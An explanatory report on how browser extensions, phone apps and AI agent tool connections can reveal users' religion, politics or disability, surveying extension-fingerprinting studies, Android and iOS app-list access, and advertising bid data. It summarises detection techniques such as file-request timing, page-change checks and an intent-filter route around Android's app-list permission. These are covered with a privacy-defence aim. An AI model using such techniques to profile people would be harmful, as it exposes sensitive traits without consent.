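# Inferring religion, politics and disability from installed software

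## What installed software can reveal, and to whom

The programs people install on their computers and phones can reveal facts about them, including their religion, political views and disabilities. Websites, app developers, advertising companies and AI companies can each detect some of these programs, often without asking the user. Privacy researchers first studied the problem in web browsers and on phones. AI systems that people connect to their calendars, bank accounts or medical devices are a newer source of the same kind of information.

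Dana, a hypothetical user, has a browser filter that hides images her religion forbids. Her phone has an app that a political party gives to volunteers who canvass door to door before an election. She has also connected her glucose monitor to an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for her, so that the agent can plan meals around her blood sugar. Different observers can notice each item.

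| Observer | Image filter in her browser | Canvassing app on her phone | Glucose monitor linked to her agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A website she visits, or another company's code on its pages | Possible, if the filter leaves a trace | Not normally | Not normally |
| Another app on her phone | Not normally | Possible, within limits set by the phone's system | Only the monitor's own phone app, if she has one |
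| An advertising company | Possible, through its code on web pages | Possible, through its code inside the app | Only through its code in the monitor's own app |
| The company that runs the agent's language model | Not normally | Not normally | Yes, when the agent sends it a description of the connection |
| The service that links the agent to the monitor | Not normally | Not normally | Yes, since it handles the readings |
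| The operator of the network she is using | Only if the filter contacts a server of its own | Possible, from connections to the party's servers | Possible, from connections to the service |

Most companies that could look may never do so. No party in the table would ordinarily get all three items. The advertising company comes closest, because its code can be both on web pages and inside apps.

### The software and the names for it

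A *software inventory* is the set of extensions, apps, tools and plugins on a person's device or account, or the part of it that an observer can detect. Dana's inventory has three revealing items, probably among dozens of ordinary ones.

Dana's image filter is a *browser extension*, a small program that changes web pages or adds functions to a browser. Google's *Get started*, a guide for developers of Chrome extensions, explains that part of an extension can run inside the web pages a person opens. The filter has to run there because the images are there. The website's own code runs on the same page, so the site may be able to detect what the filter has changed.

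The browser gives every extension an *extension ID*. In Chrome the ID is the same for every user of that extension, so anyone who has looked it up once can look for it on other people's machines. Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, explains in its documentation page *web_accessible_resources* that Firefox puts a random identifier in the addresses of an extension's files and generates a new one for every browser installation, so that websites cannot use those addresses to work out what someone has installed. These files are *web-accessible resources*, which are files inside an extension that its developer allows web pages to load. Google's *Manifest* explains that Chrome blocks web pages from loading any of an extension's files unless the developer allows it, and gives the same reason.

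An *app* is a program installed on a phone, tablet or computer. Apps and extensions can both be *assistive technology*, meaning software or hardware that helps disabled people use a device. *Assistive technology control*, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, lists functions such as presenting a page as synthesised speech, magnifying it, or accepting voice in place of a keyboard. The best-known example is a screen reader, which speaks the contents of the screen aloud. Dana could delete the canvassing app to keep her politics private, but a blind person who relies on a screen reader can't remove it without losing the use of the device.

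An *AI agent* is a system in which a language model carries out tasks by calling tools. A tool is a function that another program performs, such as looking up a calendar entry. To use a tool properly, the model needs a *tool definition*, which gives the tool's name, a description of what it does and the format of its input. For Dana's monitor, the name might be "read_glucose" and the description "returns the wearer's latest blood sugar readings".

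Many agents get their tool definitions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an *MCP server*. The agent requests a list of the server's tools, and its software can place their definitions in the model's context, the text that the model processes before it responds. Unless Dana runs a model on her own computer, the *model provider*, the company that runs the model, receives whatever goes into that context. The provider can therefore receive the glucose tool's definition even on a day when the agent never takes a reading.

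### Recognising a person and learning about one

An observer can put a software inventory to two uses, and they need different things from it.

The older worry is tracking, which means recognising the same person on another day or another website. Trackers traditionally do this by storing an identifier in the browser, usually in a cookie. They can also do it by *fingerprinting*, recognising a browser, device or program from its observable features. W3C's *Mitigating Browser Fingerprinting in Web Specifications* (2025) warns that browsers make this possible whenever they expose their settings and characteristics. Installed extensions are one such characteristic.

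Fingerprinting distinguishes people by their combination of extensions. Suppose that one person in 5 has a certain ad blocker, one in 20 a certain coupon finder and one in 100 a certain citation manager. If people chose these extensions independently, one person in 10,000 would have all three (5 × 20 × 100). A site with a million visitors would then have about 100 who match, and a fourth extension that one person in 100 uses would reduce the expected number to one. Real choices are not independent, so real figures would differ, but the principle holds. A tracker can use such a combination even if none of the extensions reveals anything about faith or health.

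*Attribute inference* is estimating a fact about a person, such as their religion, from other data about them. A single telling item is enough, because its purpose links it to the attribute. *Carnus* (Karami, Ilia and colleagues, 2020), a study of extension fingerprinting, gives examples that need little interpretation: an extension called "Ya'Muslim" for religion and one called "Don't Pay Trump" for politics. An observer who does not recognise a name can usually read the description in the extension store.

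Rarity matters much less for inferring a user's beliefs than for identifying the user. A prayer app with ten million users is nearly useless for picking out one of them, but it is still a strong hint about each user's religion. A rare programming tool makes its user much easier to recognise without revealing what they believe.

One piece of software is enough for a guess, but the guess may be wrong. A journalist might install a party's canvassing app to write about the campaign. Some people who wear glucose monitors do not have diabetes. Dana might share her computer with a more devout relative who installed the filter. How often such guesses are right depends on what share of people with and without the attribute use the software, and on how common the attribute is.

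The two uses also reinforce each other. If a company guesses Dana's religion on one website and can recognise her browser on another, it can apply the guess there too, even if it could not have detected the filter on that site.

### From a signal to a decision

Four things must happen before an installed program affects how anyone treats its owner. First, the software must expose a signal, such as when an extension alters a page, an app sends a message when it opens, or an agent transmits a tool definition. Second, an observer must collect the signal, and many signals go to parties that never record them. Third, someone must interpret it, which can be as simple as matching the program's name against a list of religious terms. The observer may do this itself, or it may sell or give the data to someone else who does. Finally, someone must use the result to choose an advertisement, set a price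 or sort a job application, though often nobody does.

Karami and colleagues describe the first part of this chain for extensions. When a person visits a website, the site tries to detect which extensions are present, compares the traces with a database of known fingerprints, and infers the visitor's traits from the resulting list. Their model doesn't cover what the site's operator then does with those traits.

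Privacy International's *How Apps on Android Share Data with Facebook* (2018) examined phone apps that contained a package of Facebook's code. Many of them sent Facebook a message as soon as the user opened them, along with the phone's advertising ID, a code that lets advertisers link activity in different apps to one user. The British privacy charity pointed out that someone with a certain Muslim prayer app, a period tracker, a job search app and a children's game could be profiled as "likely female, likely Muslim, likely job seeker, likely parent". The report showed that Facebook received data revealing which of these apps a person used. The profile, however, was the charity's own illustration of what was possible, and it said that nobody outside Facebook could know how the company used the data. Most of the apps concerned later changed their behaviour, according to Privacy International's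 *Guess what?*, updated in October 2020.

In a more recent case, LinkedIn scanned visitors' browsers for more than 6,000 extensions. The scan is evidence that the company detected extensions, but not of what it concluded from the results.

### Who the observers are

Companies other than the site a person visits can also look for installed software. In *SoK*, a survey of research on web tracking, Vekaria, Beugin and colleagues (2025) call the site a person chose to visit the first party, and anything the page loads from a different domain a third party. Third parties supply advertisements, visitor statistics and video players, among other things. When a site places a third party's script directly in its page, the browser runs that script with the page's own privileges. A statistics company whose script is on a news site could therefore look for Dana's filter just as the news site could, and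 she would have no reason to know the company was there.

On an Android phone, an app with the QUERY_ALL_PACKAGES permission can see all the other installed apps. Google's *Use of the broad package (App) visibility (QUERY_ALL_PACKAGES) permission* sets rules for apps in its Play store. It classifies the list of installed apps as "personal and sensitive information", allows the permission for programs such as antivirus software, file managers and browsers, and forbids developers from obtaining the list to sell it or share it for advertising. Google's general policy on user data also names the inventory of other apps in the same list as health data and phone contacts. Google therefore treats a list of apps as sensitive even if nobody has inferred anything from it.

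Advertising companies overlap with both groups because their code runs on other firms' web pages and inside other firms' apps. The developer of a prayer app knows only that a person prays with it, but an advertising company with code in hundreds of apps can combine that fact with the person's job search and children's games.

Model providers are newer recipients of this information. A user may connect an agent to email, a church's event calendar and a medical device, each through a different service, and the one company that runs the model can receive the definitions of all those tools together. The definitions are written in ordinary language, so the provider would not need a database of fingerprints to understand them.

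The operator of a tool server, such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP) server for Dana's monitor, sees less of her software inventory because it does not ordinarily receive the definitions of her other tools. It sees more about Dana herself because it receives the calls to its own tools, with whatever input the agent includes. Under MCP, each request also carries information about the program that sent it. The protocol's documentation advises developers of agent software to show users the input before sending it, to prevent accidental or malicious leaks.

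Network operators include broadband companies, mobile carriers and any employer or café that provides Wi-Fi. Encryption normally hides the contents of a connection from them, but they can still see that a phone has contacted a server belonging to a particular political party or medical company. Vekaria and colleagues add that the size and timing of encrypted messages can reveal more. When an agent uses an MCP server, the server's developer can have certain tool inputs copied into the headers of a web request, where equipment such as proxies and load balancers can use them to direct traffic. According to the documentation, developers should not do this with sensitive inputs, because that equipment can read them.

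### Harm from true and false guesses

A correct guess can take away a person's control over who knows their religion, politics or disability. If a recruiter who prefers not to hire religious people learned about Dana's filter, he could drop her application, and she would have no way to find out why.

A wrong guess can also hurt someone when nobody acts on it. In *Legal Analysis*, the privacy lawyer Max Schrems describes how the Austrian postal service used statistical data, not software inventories, to estimate which parties millions of people favoured. An attorney asked to see his file and found that he supposedly had a high affinity for the right-wing Freedom Party. He called the label insulting, shameful and damaging to his reputation, and sued for €1,000. The postal service had not passed his data to anyone, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Mere infringement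 of the GDPR does not give rise to a right* (2023). He was complaining about the label itself, so the harm arose at the interpretation stage of the chain, and no decision followed.

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives stricter protection to *special category data*, which include personal data revealing religious beliefs or political opinions and data concerning health. Organisations may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The Austrian courts applied Article 9 to the postal service's estimates, which named a party, but it is harder to say whether the article covers a list of apps from which no one has yet drawn a conclusion.

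## How a website detects browser extensions

No browser gives web pages a list of the visitor's extensions. According to Karami and colleagues, browsers withhold the list because of the risk to privacy. A page therefore has to look for indirect evidence, such as a file that only one extension contains or a button that only one extension adds.

To recognise an extension, the site needs a database of the traces that extensions leave. The site's operator, or a company that supplies it with code, builds the database in advance by downloading extensions from the public store, running each in a test browser and recording what a page can observe. Whoever builds it has to repeat this whenever an extension's developer releases a new version.

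Researchers usually count only the extensions that any website could detect. An extension that works on a single shopping site leaves no traces elsewhere, though that site might detect it. The studies below concern desktop browsers, because Chrome's mobile version did not support extensions when Karami and colleagues wrote.

### Requesting an extension's files

The simplest method is for a script on the page to request one of an extension's web-accessible resources, which are files that websites can load. In Chrome, each of these files has a predictable address, made up of the extension ID and the file's location inside the extension. If the file loads, the visitor has the extension. If the request fails, the visitor doesn't have it, has switched it off, or has a version that blocks this site from loading the file.

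Gulyas, Some and colleagues (2018) point out in *To Extend or not to Extend* that a small image is enough for the test, and that a successful load shows for certain that the extension is installed. Sjösten, Van Acker and Sabelfeld (2017) were the first to try the method on the whole Chrome store, in *Discovering Browser Extensions via Web Accessible Resources*. They could detect 12,154 of 43,429 free extensions, or 28%.

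A page can sometimes detect an extension by timing how long the browser takes to refuse a request for its files. This can work even when the extension protects its files with a secret token that changes at every request, which prevents the page from loading them. BrowserLeaks' *Chrome Extensions Detection*, a public demonstration page, gives an example with 100 requests to an extension that does not exist and 100 to uBlock Origin, an ad blocker. The browser took an average of 0.33 milliseconds to refuse requests to the nonexistent extension and 0.48 milliseconds to refuse those to uBlock Origin. A single measurement would be unreliable, but 82 of the 100 requests to uBlock Origin were slower.

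Extension developers can't remove this delay, because it arises inside Chrome. BrowserLeaks reports that the method affects every browser built on Chrome's open-source code except Brave. Karami and colleagues report that an earlier timing attack detected all 10,620 extensions its inventors tested, in both Chrome and Firefox, but that result applies to browsers from before 2020.

### Looking for changes to the page

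Many extensions change web pages, and a page's own scripts can check for those changes. Ad blockers are the easiest to detect. The site adds an invisible dummy advertisement, waits a moment, and checks whether something has deleted it, hidden it or shrunk it to nothing. *A Large-scale Empirical Analysis of Browser Fingerprints Properties for Web Authentication* (2020) used this test, which shows that the visitor has an ad blocker but not which one. The same study recognised other extensions by the distinctive marks they left on the page. For example, the writing assistant Grammarly added a label to record that it had loaded.

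A site could look for Dana's image filter in much the same way, by including a picture that the filter would hide and checking whether it is still there. This would work only if the filter runs on every site and reacts to that picture.

To detect thousands of extensions by the changes they make to a page, Karami and colleagues built a test page designed to trigger them. It contained every type of HTML element, because some extensions act only when they find a particular one. A password manager, for example, may do nothing until it finds a login form. Other extensions react only to certain words, for example by replacing a politician's name with a joke. To find those words, the researchers opened each extension's page in the Chrome store with and without the extension running and compared the text. Words found this way accounted for 7.6% of the extensions they detected through page changes.

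The Carnus system recorded what each extension added to and removed from a test page. It visited the page three times with each extension so that it could discard content that changed between visits, such as the time of day. For a real visitor, it would record the same kinds of changes and search them for known patterns. Short patterns had to match exactly, while longer ones could differ slightly.

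Comparing the page before and after misses anything an extension adds and quickly removes. A later system, Chronos, monitored the page continuously to catch such changes. Page comparison also fails when an extension does nothing until the user clicks on it, and it can't distinguish two extensions that make identical changes.

Other extensions alter a page's appearance by inserting a *style sheet*, a set of rules for properties such as colour, size and visibility. To detect a known extension, the page creates an element that the extension's rules would change, then reads the element's colour or size. An unexpected value suggests the extension is present. *Peeking through the window* (Agarwal, Fass and Stock, 2024) traces this method to work by Laperdrix and colleagues in 2021. The method fails if the browser prevents the extension's styles from affecting elements the page can inspect.

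### Listening for messages and network requests

An extension has several parts, and some of them communicate by posting messages inside the open page. Any script on the page can receive these messages, so a site only has to record them and compare them with messages that known extensions send. Scripts on the page cannot receive messages that stay between an extension's internal parts.

Extensions also fetch files from the internet, such as scripts or button images. Browsers record the files loaded for each page to help developers find out what is slow, and the page's scripts can read this record. The site's operator knows which files the page needs, so any others in the record probably came from an extension. Karami and colleagues found one shopping extension that always loaded the same two scripts from a retailer's servers. The record does not include requests from an extension's background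 part, which runs separately from any page.

### What Carnus could detect

Karami and colleagues applied four of these methods to 102,482 Chrome extensions: file requests, page changes, messages and network requests. Their system, Carnus, could detect 29,428 of them, or about 29%, some by more than one method.

| What the page checks | Extensions detected | Detected by this method alone |
|---|---:|---:|
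| Web-accessible resources | 25,866 | 23,046 |
| Changes to the page | 5,793 | 2,998 |
| Network requests | 859 | 181 |
| Messages | 450 | 105 |

Most of Carnus's detections therefore depended on the predictable addresses of extension files in Chrome. If those addresses had been unpredictable, Carnus would have detected 6,382 extensions.

People usually have several extensions, which can interfere with each other. The researchers installed between 2 and 10 randomly chosen extensions at once and repeated the test 100 times for each number. Carnus found between 97% and 99% of them. It could already detect each of these extensions when installed alone, so the figures measure how well it coped with combinations, not what share of an ordinary person's extensions a site could find.

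Carnus also reported extensions that were not installed. These false positives averaged 4.77% of the number of extensions installed. The rate was 5.4% for visitors with five extensions, or roughly one false detection for every four such visitors. The errors usually occurred because the combined changes of two extensions resembled those of a third, or because Carnus allowed small differences when comparing patterns.

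Including extensions with identical traces raises the average to 8.1%. One developer offered three web filters that did the same thing under different names, and Carnus could not distinguish between them. This is a problem for a tracker that wants a precise fingerprint, but much less so for someone guessing at the user's beliefs, because the three filters serve the same purpose. Falsely detecting an unrelated extension is more serious, since it could lead a tracker to attribute a religion or an illness to someone who has no software connected with either.

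The visitor had to stay on the page only while the browser did its part of the work, which took 8.77 seconds on average on a desktop computer with four extensions. The server then needed another 3.62 seconds. Checking for only a few chosen extensions would take much less work.

The researchers did not run Carnus against real users. They showed that a website could detect these extensions in 2020, but did not establish that any website did.

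### Extensions that wait for the user

Carnus visited its test page without clicking or typing, so it missed extensions that respond only to user actions. Google Translate's extension, for example, opens a small window when the user highlights a word. Solomos, Ilia and colleagues (2022), in *The Dangers of Human Touch*, simulated such actions and recorded how extensions responded. The researchers could identify 4,971 extensions, 36% of which earlier methods could not detect.

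A site can wait for the visitor to highlight a word, or its script can fake the action. Browsers label each event to show whether it came from a real user, but an extension has to check the label. About 67% of the extensions that needed mouse or keyboard input did not check, so a page could trigger them with fake input. A page could test for 20 extensions this way in under 400 milliseconds.

The researchers wrote a tool that adds the missing check to an extension's code. This stops faked actions from triggering the extension, but a site can still observe how the extension responds when the visitor really highlights a word or presses a key.

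### Traces left while scripts run

A website can sometimes detect an extension that doesn't change the visible page. Chrome normally separates an extension's scripts from the page's scripts, so both can work on the page's contents but neither can see the other's variables. Extensions sometimes need more access, so they insert another script directly into the page, where it runs alongside the site's own scripts.

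Agarwal and colleagues examined what these inserted scripts reveal. Their test page replaced hundreds of JavaScript's built-in functions, such as the one that goes through a list item by item, with versions that recorded each call and then did the normal job, so the extension kept working. When the extension's script called one of these functions, the page could obtain a *stack trace*, a list of the functions running at that moment, with the file and line number of each. The file name and line number could be enough to identify the extension.

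The page also searched for variables that neither the site nor the browser had created, and for data that extensions had saved in the site's cookies or other storage. Like Carnus, it recorded the extensions' messages. To rule out chance, the researchers visited the page nine times and kept only the traces that appeared every time.

The researchers started with 156,997 Chrome extensions and selected the 37,697 that had the permissions to leave such traces on any site. Of these, 2,747 were uniquely detectable, with more than 169 million installations between them. The researchers could identify 1,753 from stack traces alone, and 1,569 even after removing the extension IDs from the stack traces, as if Chrome had randomised every ID.

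The total is far below Carnus's 29,428, but Agarwal and colleagues left out web-accessible resources and page changes, the two methods that had found the most extensions in 2020. Their result shows how much a site could still learn if browsers blocked those two methods. In Carnus's own collection, they found 180 extensions that Carnus had missed. If every extension had had a random ID, they would have found 484 that Carnus could not.

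They also detected 572 extensions in Firefox, which already randomises its identifiers. With 2 to 10 detectable extensions running together in Chrome, their method found 98% on average. Its false positive rate was 0.4%, but they calculated this relative to the number of detectable extensions, so it is not comparable with Carnus's 4.77%. In another test, closer to ordinary use, they mixed in extensions from the wider group of 37,697, and the method found 99.1% of the detectable ones that had loaded.

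### Detecting how someone has set up an extension

The studies above treat an extension as either present or absent. Solomos, Nikiforakis and Polakis (2024), in *Harnessing Multiplicity*, showed that a site can sometimes also detect how a user has configured an extension. They built a system called Hecate that read the names of an extension's settings from its storage, generated plausible values such as other colours, sizes or languages, and recorded how each setting changed a test page. Hecate needed access to the settings only at this preparatory stage, because during a visit the site would look only at the changes to its own page.

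Hecate found more than one pattern for 509 extensions that were already detectable. About half of these had only one additional pattern, and around 5% had more than 100. Hecate could also detect 88 extensions that earlier methods had missed, for a total of 597.

In a study of 375 people, the system could single out 96, or about a quarter, by their extensions. Most participants came from Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and many had extensions for that work, so the share may differ among other people. Twelve participants used Dark Reader, which darkens web pages, and each had set a slightly different background colour, so a page could tell all twelve apart. In a follow-up with ten people, an extension that offered only three choices did not single anyone out.

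A site that knows only an extension's default pattern may also fail to recognise the extension once a user has changed its settings, so the earlier studies probably overestimated how many extensions they would detect in real use.

The researchers wanted to tell users apart and did not try to infer anything sensitive from their settings. But settings could sometimes reveal more than the extension itself. Many people darken their screens, for instance, but a reading extension set to very large text and extreme contrast would suggest poor eyesight.

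According to the paper, websites already look for ad blockers, and the FingerprintJS framework, which recognises browsers by their features, includes extension detection. Neither is evidence that a company has used extensions to infer a visitor's religion, politics or disability.

### More recent counts

The Hecate study collected 23,269 Chrome extensions that work on all websites in March 2024. Chronos, the system that watches a page continuously, could detect 5,124 of them, or 22%. The share was 32% for an older collection, gathered between 2018 and 2021. The two samples contain different extensions, so the drop does not prove that extensions have become harder to detect.

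The store has also grown. Fass (2026), in *On the Security and Privacy Risks of Browser Extensions*, put it at about 250,000 extensions with almost two billion active users. For its account of detection, her June 2026 talk still relied on the 2024 study she wrote with Agarwal and Stock. Multiplying 250,000 by Carnus's 29% would give a misleading estimate of how many extensions are detectable now, because Carnus depended mainly on file addresses and Chrome has since changed the rules for them.

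### Defences built into browsers

Firefox puts random identifiers in the addresses of extension files, which blocks the method that produced most of Carnus's results. Websites can still detect an extension from the changes it makes to a page or the scripts it inserts.

Extension identifiers can also be used to track people. If an extension places one of its own files in a page, the file's address reveals the identifier to the site. *Latex Gloves* (2019) warned that an attacker could then use it as a reliable fingerprint of the user. In a discussion of the same weakness under a request mixedpuppy opened on Mozilla's bug tracker, one contributor pointed out that Firefox keeps the identifier for as long as the extension remains installed, whereas Safari changes it every session. A long-lived identifier makes it harder for a site to learn what someone has installed, but easier to recognise the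 same person on a later visit.

Chrome has kept fixed extension IDs but given developers two ways to limit which sites can use them. One is part of Manifest V3, the current format for Chrome extensions, and lets a developer list the sites that may load each file. This works well for an extension that serves a few sites. An extension that needs its files on every site has to allow them all, including sites that request the files only to check whether the extension is installed.

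Chrome offers dynamic URLs, which replace the extension ID in a file's address with a random one. *PSA* (Dunk, 2024), a notice from Google's team for extension developers, announced that Chrome would support them from version 130. Developers have to switch the feature on. At least one popular programming tool had already enabled it in the extensions it produced, but earlier versions of Chrome ignored the setting. When version 130 began applying it, some published extensions stopped working. By the time Google had a fix ready on 25 October, about two weeks after the announcement, the tool's makers had changed its default setting.

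Agarwal and colleagues found that 109 of the extensions they could detect used the option. It would not have protected those extensions from their method, which works without a known file address. Their data date from January 2024, nine months before Chrome 130, so the count is a poor guide to how many extensions use the option today.

In 2026 Google finished removing the older Manifest V2 format, which could not limit an exposed file to chosen sites. According to Tech Times' *Google Kills uBlock Origin in Chrome June 30* (2026), Chrome 150, scheduled for 30 June, removed the last setting that kept such extensions running. This ended one source of exposure, but extensions in the new format can still open their files to every site, and 1,611 of the 2,747 extensions that Agarwal and colleagues detected already used the new format.

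### Defences proposed by researchers

CloakX, which Trickel and colleagues proposed in 2019, is designed to disguise an extension's traces. It gives random names to the elements an extension adds to a page, inserts meaningless elements and randomises the locations of the extension's files.

Karami and colleagues calculated how well Carnus would perform against CloakX. Carnus had detected 5,793 extensions through page changes, and nearly half of these detections did not depend on the names that CloakX alters. Many of the other extensions had other distinctive features, such as the text of a label or the address of an image. In the best case for the attacker, 87.9% of the extensions would remain detectable. If Carnus could not filter out any of CloakX's random additions, 83.6% would.

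These percentages understate CloakX's protection because they exclude web-accessible resources. Karami and colleagues accepted that CloakX stops file requests, the only method that worked for 23,046 of their 29,428 extensions. CloakX would therefore have protected most of the extensions against Carnus as a whole.

Later proposals separate what the user sees from what the site can inspect. In 2021, Laperdrix and colleagues suggested that extensions put their changes in a shielded part of the page. A year later, Karami and colleagues proposed keeping two copies of the page, one for the site's scripts and another for the user and the extensions. Dana's filter could then hide a picture on her screen without changing the site's copy. Hecate's developers expect this approach to work against their system because Hecate relies on page changes.

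It does not stop the method of Agarwal and colleagues. An extension's inserted scripts still run among the site's scripts, and both still use the same cookies and storage. The researchers therefore suggest also giving extensions a separate space for their variables and functions. They acknowledge that this could break extensions that need to interact with a site's code, and that browser makers would find it hard to identify those extensions automatically.

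Developers can make some extensions harder to detect, for example by saving data in the extension's private storage instead of the site's. They can also lock JavaScript's built-in functions before the page can replace them. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that with every possible function locked, a site could still detect 829 of the 1,769 extensions that had been detectable through their function calls. Locking might also break websites that modify these functions for legitimate reasons.

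The researchers sent warnings about 1,594 Chrome and 273 Firefox extensions. Thirty developers replied. Sixteen acknowledged the problem, and two said they would try to reduce it. Four others said they knew about it but could not avoid it without losing features, as with extensions that connect a cryptocurrency wallet to a website.

Another approach lets users choose which sites an extension may work on. Karami and colleagues welcomed such controls but warned that many people would find them confusing, and that any approved site could still detect the extension. The controls suit a coupon finder used on three shopping sites, but a person who relies on an extension to enlarge text would have to approve nearly every site they read.

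## How phone apps, desktop programs and accessibility settings are exposed

For years, Android let any app get a list of all the other apps on the phone, whereas browsers have never given web pages a list of extensions. An app only had to call getInstalledApplications() or getInstalledPackages(). *Leave my apps alone!* (Scoccia, Kanj and colleagues, 2020) points out that these calls required no permission and gave the user no sign that they had happened.

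Google provided these functions so that apps could work together. Scoccia and colleagues give the example of a Philippine income tax app that searched the list for a calculator. Advertisers were also interested in the list. Pham, Dacosta and colleagues report in *HideMyApp* (2019) that Twitter drew criticism in 2014 for collecting it to target advertisements. They add that an app could check for one app by name, or have Android notify it whenever the user installed something new, without requesting the whole list.

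### What Android 11 changed

Google explains that an app built for Android 11, released in 2020, or a later version sees only some of the other installed apps by default. If it needs to see more, its developer has to declare them in the *manifest*, a configuration file that comes with every app. For example, a shopping app that shows customers which payment apps they can use can name those apps in its manifest.

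The QUERY_ALL_PACKAGES permission restores an app's view of all installed apps, but an app in the Play store needs Google's approval to use it. XDA Developers' *Google Play Store won't allow apps to scan for other apps* reported that Google planned to apply this rule from 5 May 2021 and then postponed it because of the pandemic. Google permits antivirus software and certain other types of app to use the permission. It may also make temporary exceptions for gambling apps that must verify a player's location, and for banking and wallet apps that need the list for security. Personal loan apps do not qualify for the banking exception.

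### The routes that remain

An app's manifest is easy to extract, so anyone can check which other apps it declares. In March 2025 the blogger peabee did this for about 50 popular Indian apps and reported in *Everyone knows all the apps on your phone* that most of the lists were reasonable, but a few were very long. The food delivery company Swiggy listed 154 apps, including the Xbox and PlayStation apps. Its separate app for delivery riders checked for loan apps and for games such as Ludo King.

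The lenders KreditBee and Moneyview had the longest lists, with 860 and 944 apps. Google's rules bar loan apps from using QUERY_ALL_PACKAGES, but a lender can learn nearly as much by naming hundreds of apps individually. KreditBee's list included Hindu temple apps, astrology apps and an app that shows Muslims the direction of prayer. peabee took this as a sign that the company had chosen the apps deliberately. The company may instead have simply listed popular apps, since most of those on the list had tens of millions of downloads. Either way, KreditBee's app could detect a borrower's prayer app. The manifest does not show whether KreditBee recorded the result or used it in a lending decision.

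The blogger then found that a developer can declare a type of app instead of a name, using an *intent filter*, which describes an action the other app can perform. The ACTION_MAIN filter matches any app that has a screen to open, which nearly all apps do. The blogger built a small test app with this filter, and it received a list of all the apps on the phone without the QUERY_ALL_PACKAGES permission. Of 47 Indian apps, 31 had the filter. Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat also had it, but WhatsApp, Spotify and Amazon did not.

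The blogger chose the 47 apps because they came to mind, so two thirds is not an estimate for the whole Play store. Some of the 31 apps may have the filter for a harmless reason. But the filter gives all of them access that Google's permission was supposed to control, and their users are not told.

*Permission Granted?* (Gagel, Heider and Heid, 2026), a study from the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology in Germany, has since examined a larger group, the 2,000 most popular apps on Google Play. Some of them already used an alternative way to obtain the list of installed apps. The researchers told Google about this method and report that it remains unrestricted on purpose.

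### How many apps collect the list

The best measurements of actual collection come from before Android 11. Pham and colleagues took the 60 most popular free apps in each category of the American Play store, which left 2,917 after they removed duplicates and some special cases. They searched each app's code for the two functions that return the full list of installed apps, and found them in 57% of the apps. They then ran every app for ten minutes on a phone that recorded the app's function calls, and 19.2% requested the list in that time.

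The true share of apps that request the list probably lay between 19.2% and 57%. An app can contain code that never runs, so the 57% may be too high. The 19.2% is a minimum, because ten minutes of automated use would miss an app that requests the list only after the user has logged in or made a purchase. Neither test could show whether the list then left the phone.

Of the 1,674 apps that either test had caught, only 129 had a privacy policy that mentioned collecting the list. Some developers also misunderstood Google's rules. Of the 162 policies in the whole sample that mentioned the list, 76 classed it as non-personal information, although Google considers it personal.

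Many developers may not have known that their apps requested the list of installed apps, because the request often came from someone else's code. Developers build apps partly from *software development kits* (SDKs), packages of ready-made code for jobs such as showing advertisements or counting users. Only 13.9% of the apps in the HideMyApp study had the functions that request the list in code written by the app's own developer. Scoccia and colleagues found the same pattern in 14,342 free Play apps from 2019. More than a third of the code packages that requested the list were for advertising, and a few popular ones accounted for over 33% of all the requests from bundled code. CPO Magazine reports that just over 30% of the Play apps in the study requested the list, compared with just under 3% of a group of open-source apps.

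An SDK runs as part of its host app and has the same permissions. If a user lets a weather app read her location, the advertising code in the app can read it too. Heid, Sonntag and Heider found that half of third-party code packages try to use permissions granted to the host app. An advertising company can therefore see the list of installed apps without Google's approval if its code is inside an app that can already see the list.

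The most detailed evidence from after Android 11 concerns SDKs. *Assessing Privacy Compliance of Android Third-Party SDKs* (Meng, Yan and colleagues, 2024) examined 158 widely used SDKs from Google's index and a Chinese one. It traced how personal data could move through each SDK's code, from the function that reads it to a point where it leaves the app, usually over the internet. Of the 109 SDKs with a privacy policy, 22 read the list of installed apps without disclosing it, more than for any other type of data.

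The researchers found no path in the October 2022 versions by which a kit read the list of installed apps and then sent it anywhere. A year later, they found 53 in newer versions of the same kits. Over the same period, the number of paths that shared location fell by 72%. Meng and colleagues link the decline in several other kinds of data to the restrictions Android 10 placed on device identifiers, so the kits' makers may have turned to the app list as a substitute. However, the 53 paths could all belong to a handful of kits, and a path in the code doesn't prove that any phone sent the list.

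At least one company, Credolab, has described what it does with the app list. It sells an SDK to lenders, and an older version of its documentation, *Query All Packages*, gives them a statement to paste into their request for Google's permission. According to the statement, Credolab uses the data to detect fraud in loan and credit card applications, and calculates more than 100,000 "highly predictive features" from it. The results can affect a financial decision, but the statement does not mention religion, politics or health.

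### The narrower view on an iPhone

Apple does not give iPhone apps a list of the other apps on the phone. An app can only check for particular ones, through their *URL schemes*. A URL scheme is the first part of an address, such as "https", and an app can register one so that links beginning with it open the app. Another app can then use iOS to check whether anything on the phone would open such a link.

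According to Apple's *canOpenURL(_:)*, the developer must declare in advance which URL schemes the app will test, and the method always returns false for any other. Since iOS 15, an app can declare at most 50. In *canOpenURL returned an incorrect result in iOS 15 run in Xcode13* (2021), a thread on Apple's forum, a developer who had reported the limit as a bug posted Apple's reply that the change was intentional and meant to make it harder for apps to find out what else was installed.

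Apple has since halved the limit to 25 schemes for apps built for iOS 27, which came out on 14 September 2026 according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 27*. It has also marked the function as outdated and advises developers to try opening the link instead and handle any failure. Crosley points out in *canOpenURL Is Deprecated* that this makes secret checks much harder, because a successful attempt brings the other app onto the screen. But the function still works, and Apple has not given privacy as its reason for retiring it.

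The limit does little to prevent attribute inference, because checking for 25 URL schemes is enough to learn whether a user has one of the leading Muslim prayer apps. Pham and colleagues made this objection when the limit was still 50. However, the test cannot detect a prayer app that has not registered a scheme, and Apple's reviewers can see which schemes a developer has declared.

### An app's own name in advertising data

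Showing advertisements can expose an app even if no other app checks whether it is installed. When an app has space for an advertisement, an advertising exchange usually auctions it automatically to many possible buyers. The exchange sends each buyer a *bid request*, a message describing the space and the person who will see the advertisement.

The message identifies the app. Yandex's *Working with official and alternative app stores* gives a sample with the app's name, its unique package name, its category and a link to its app store page. Buyers use the link to learn more about the app before deciding how much to bid. Some exchanges let a developer hide the name. BidMachine's *App* allows an alias in the name field but still requires the package name, which anyone can look up in the store. TripleLift's *App Object* also requires the package name.

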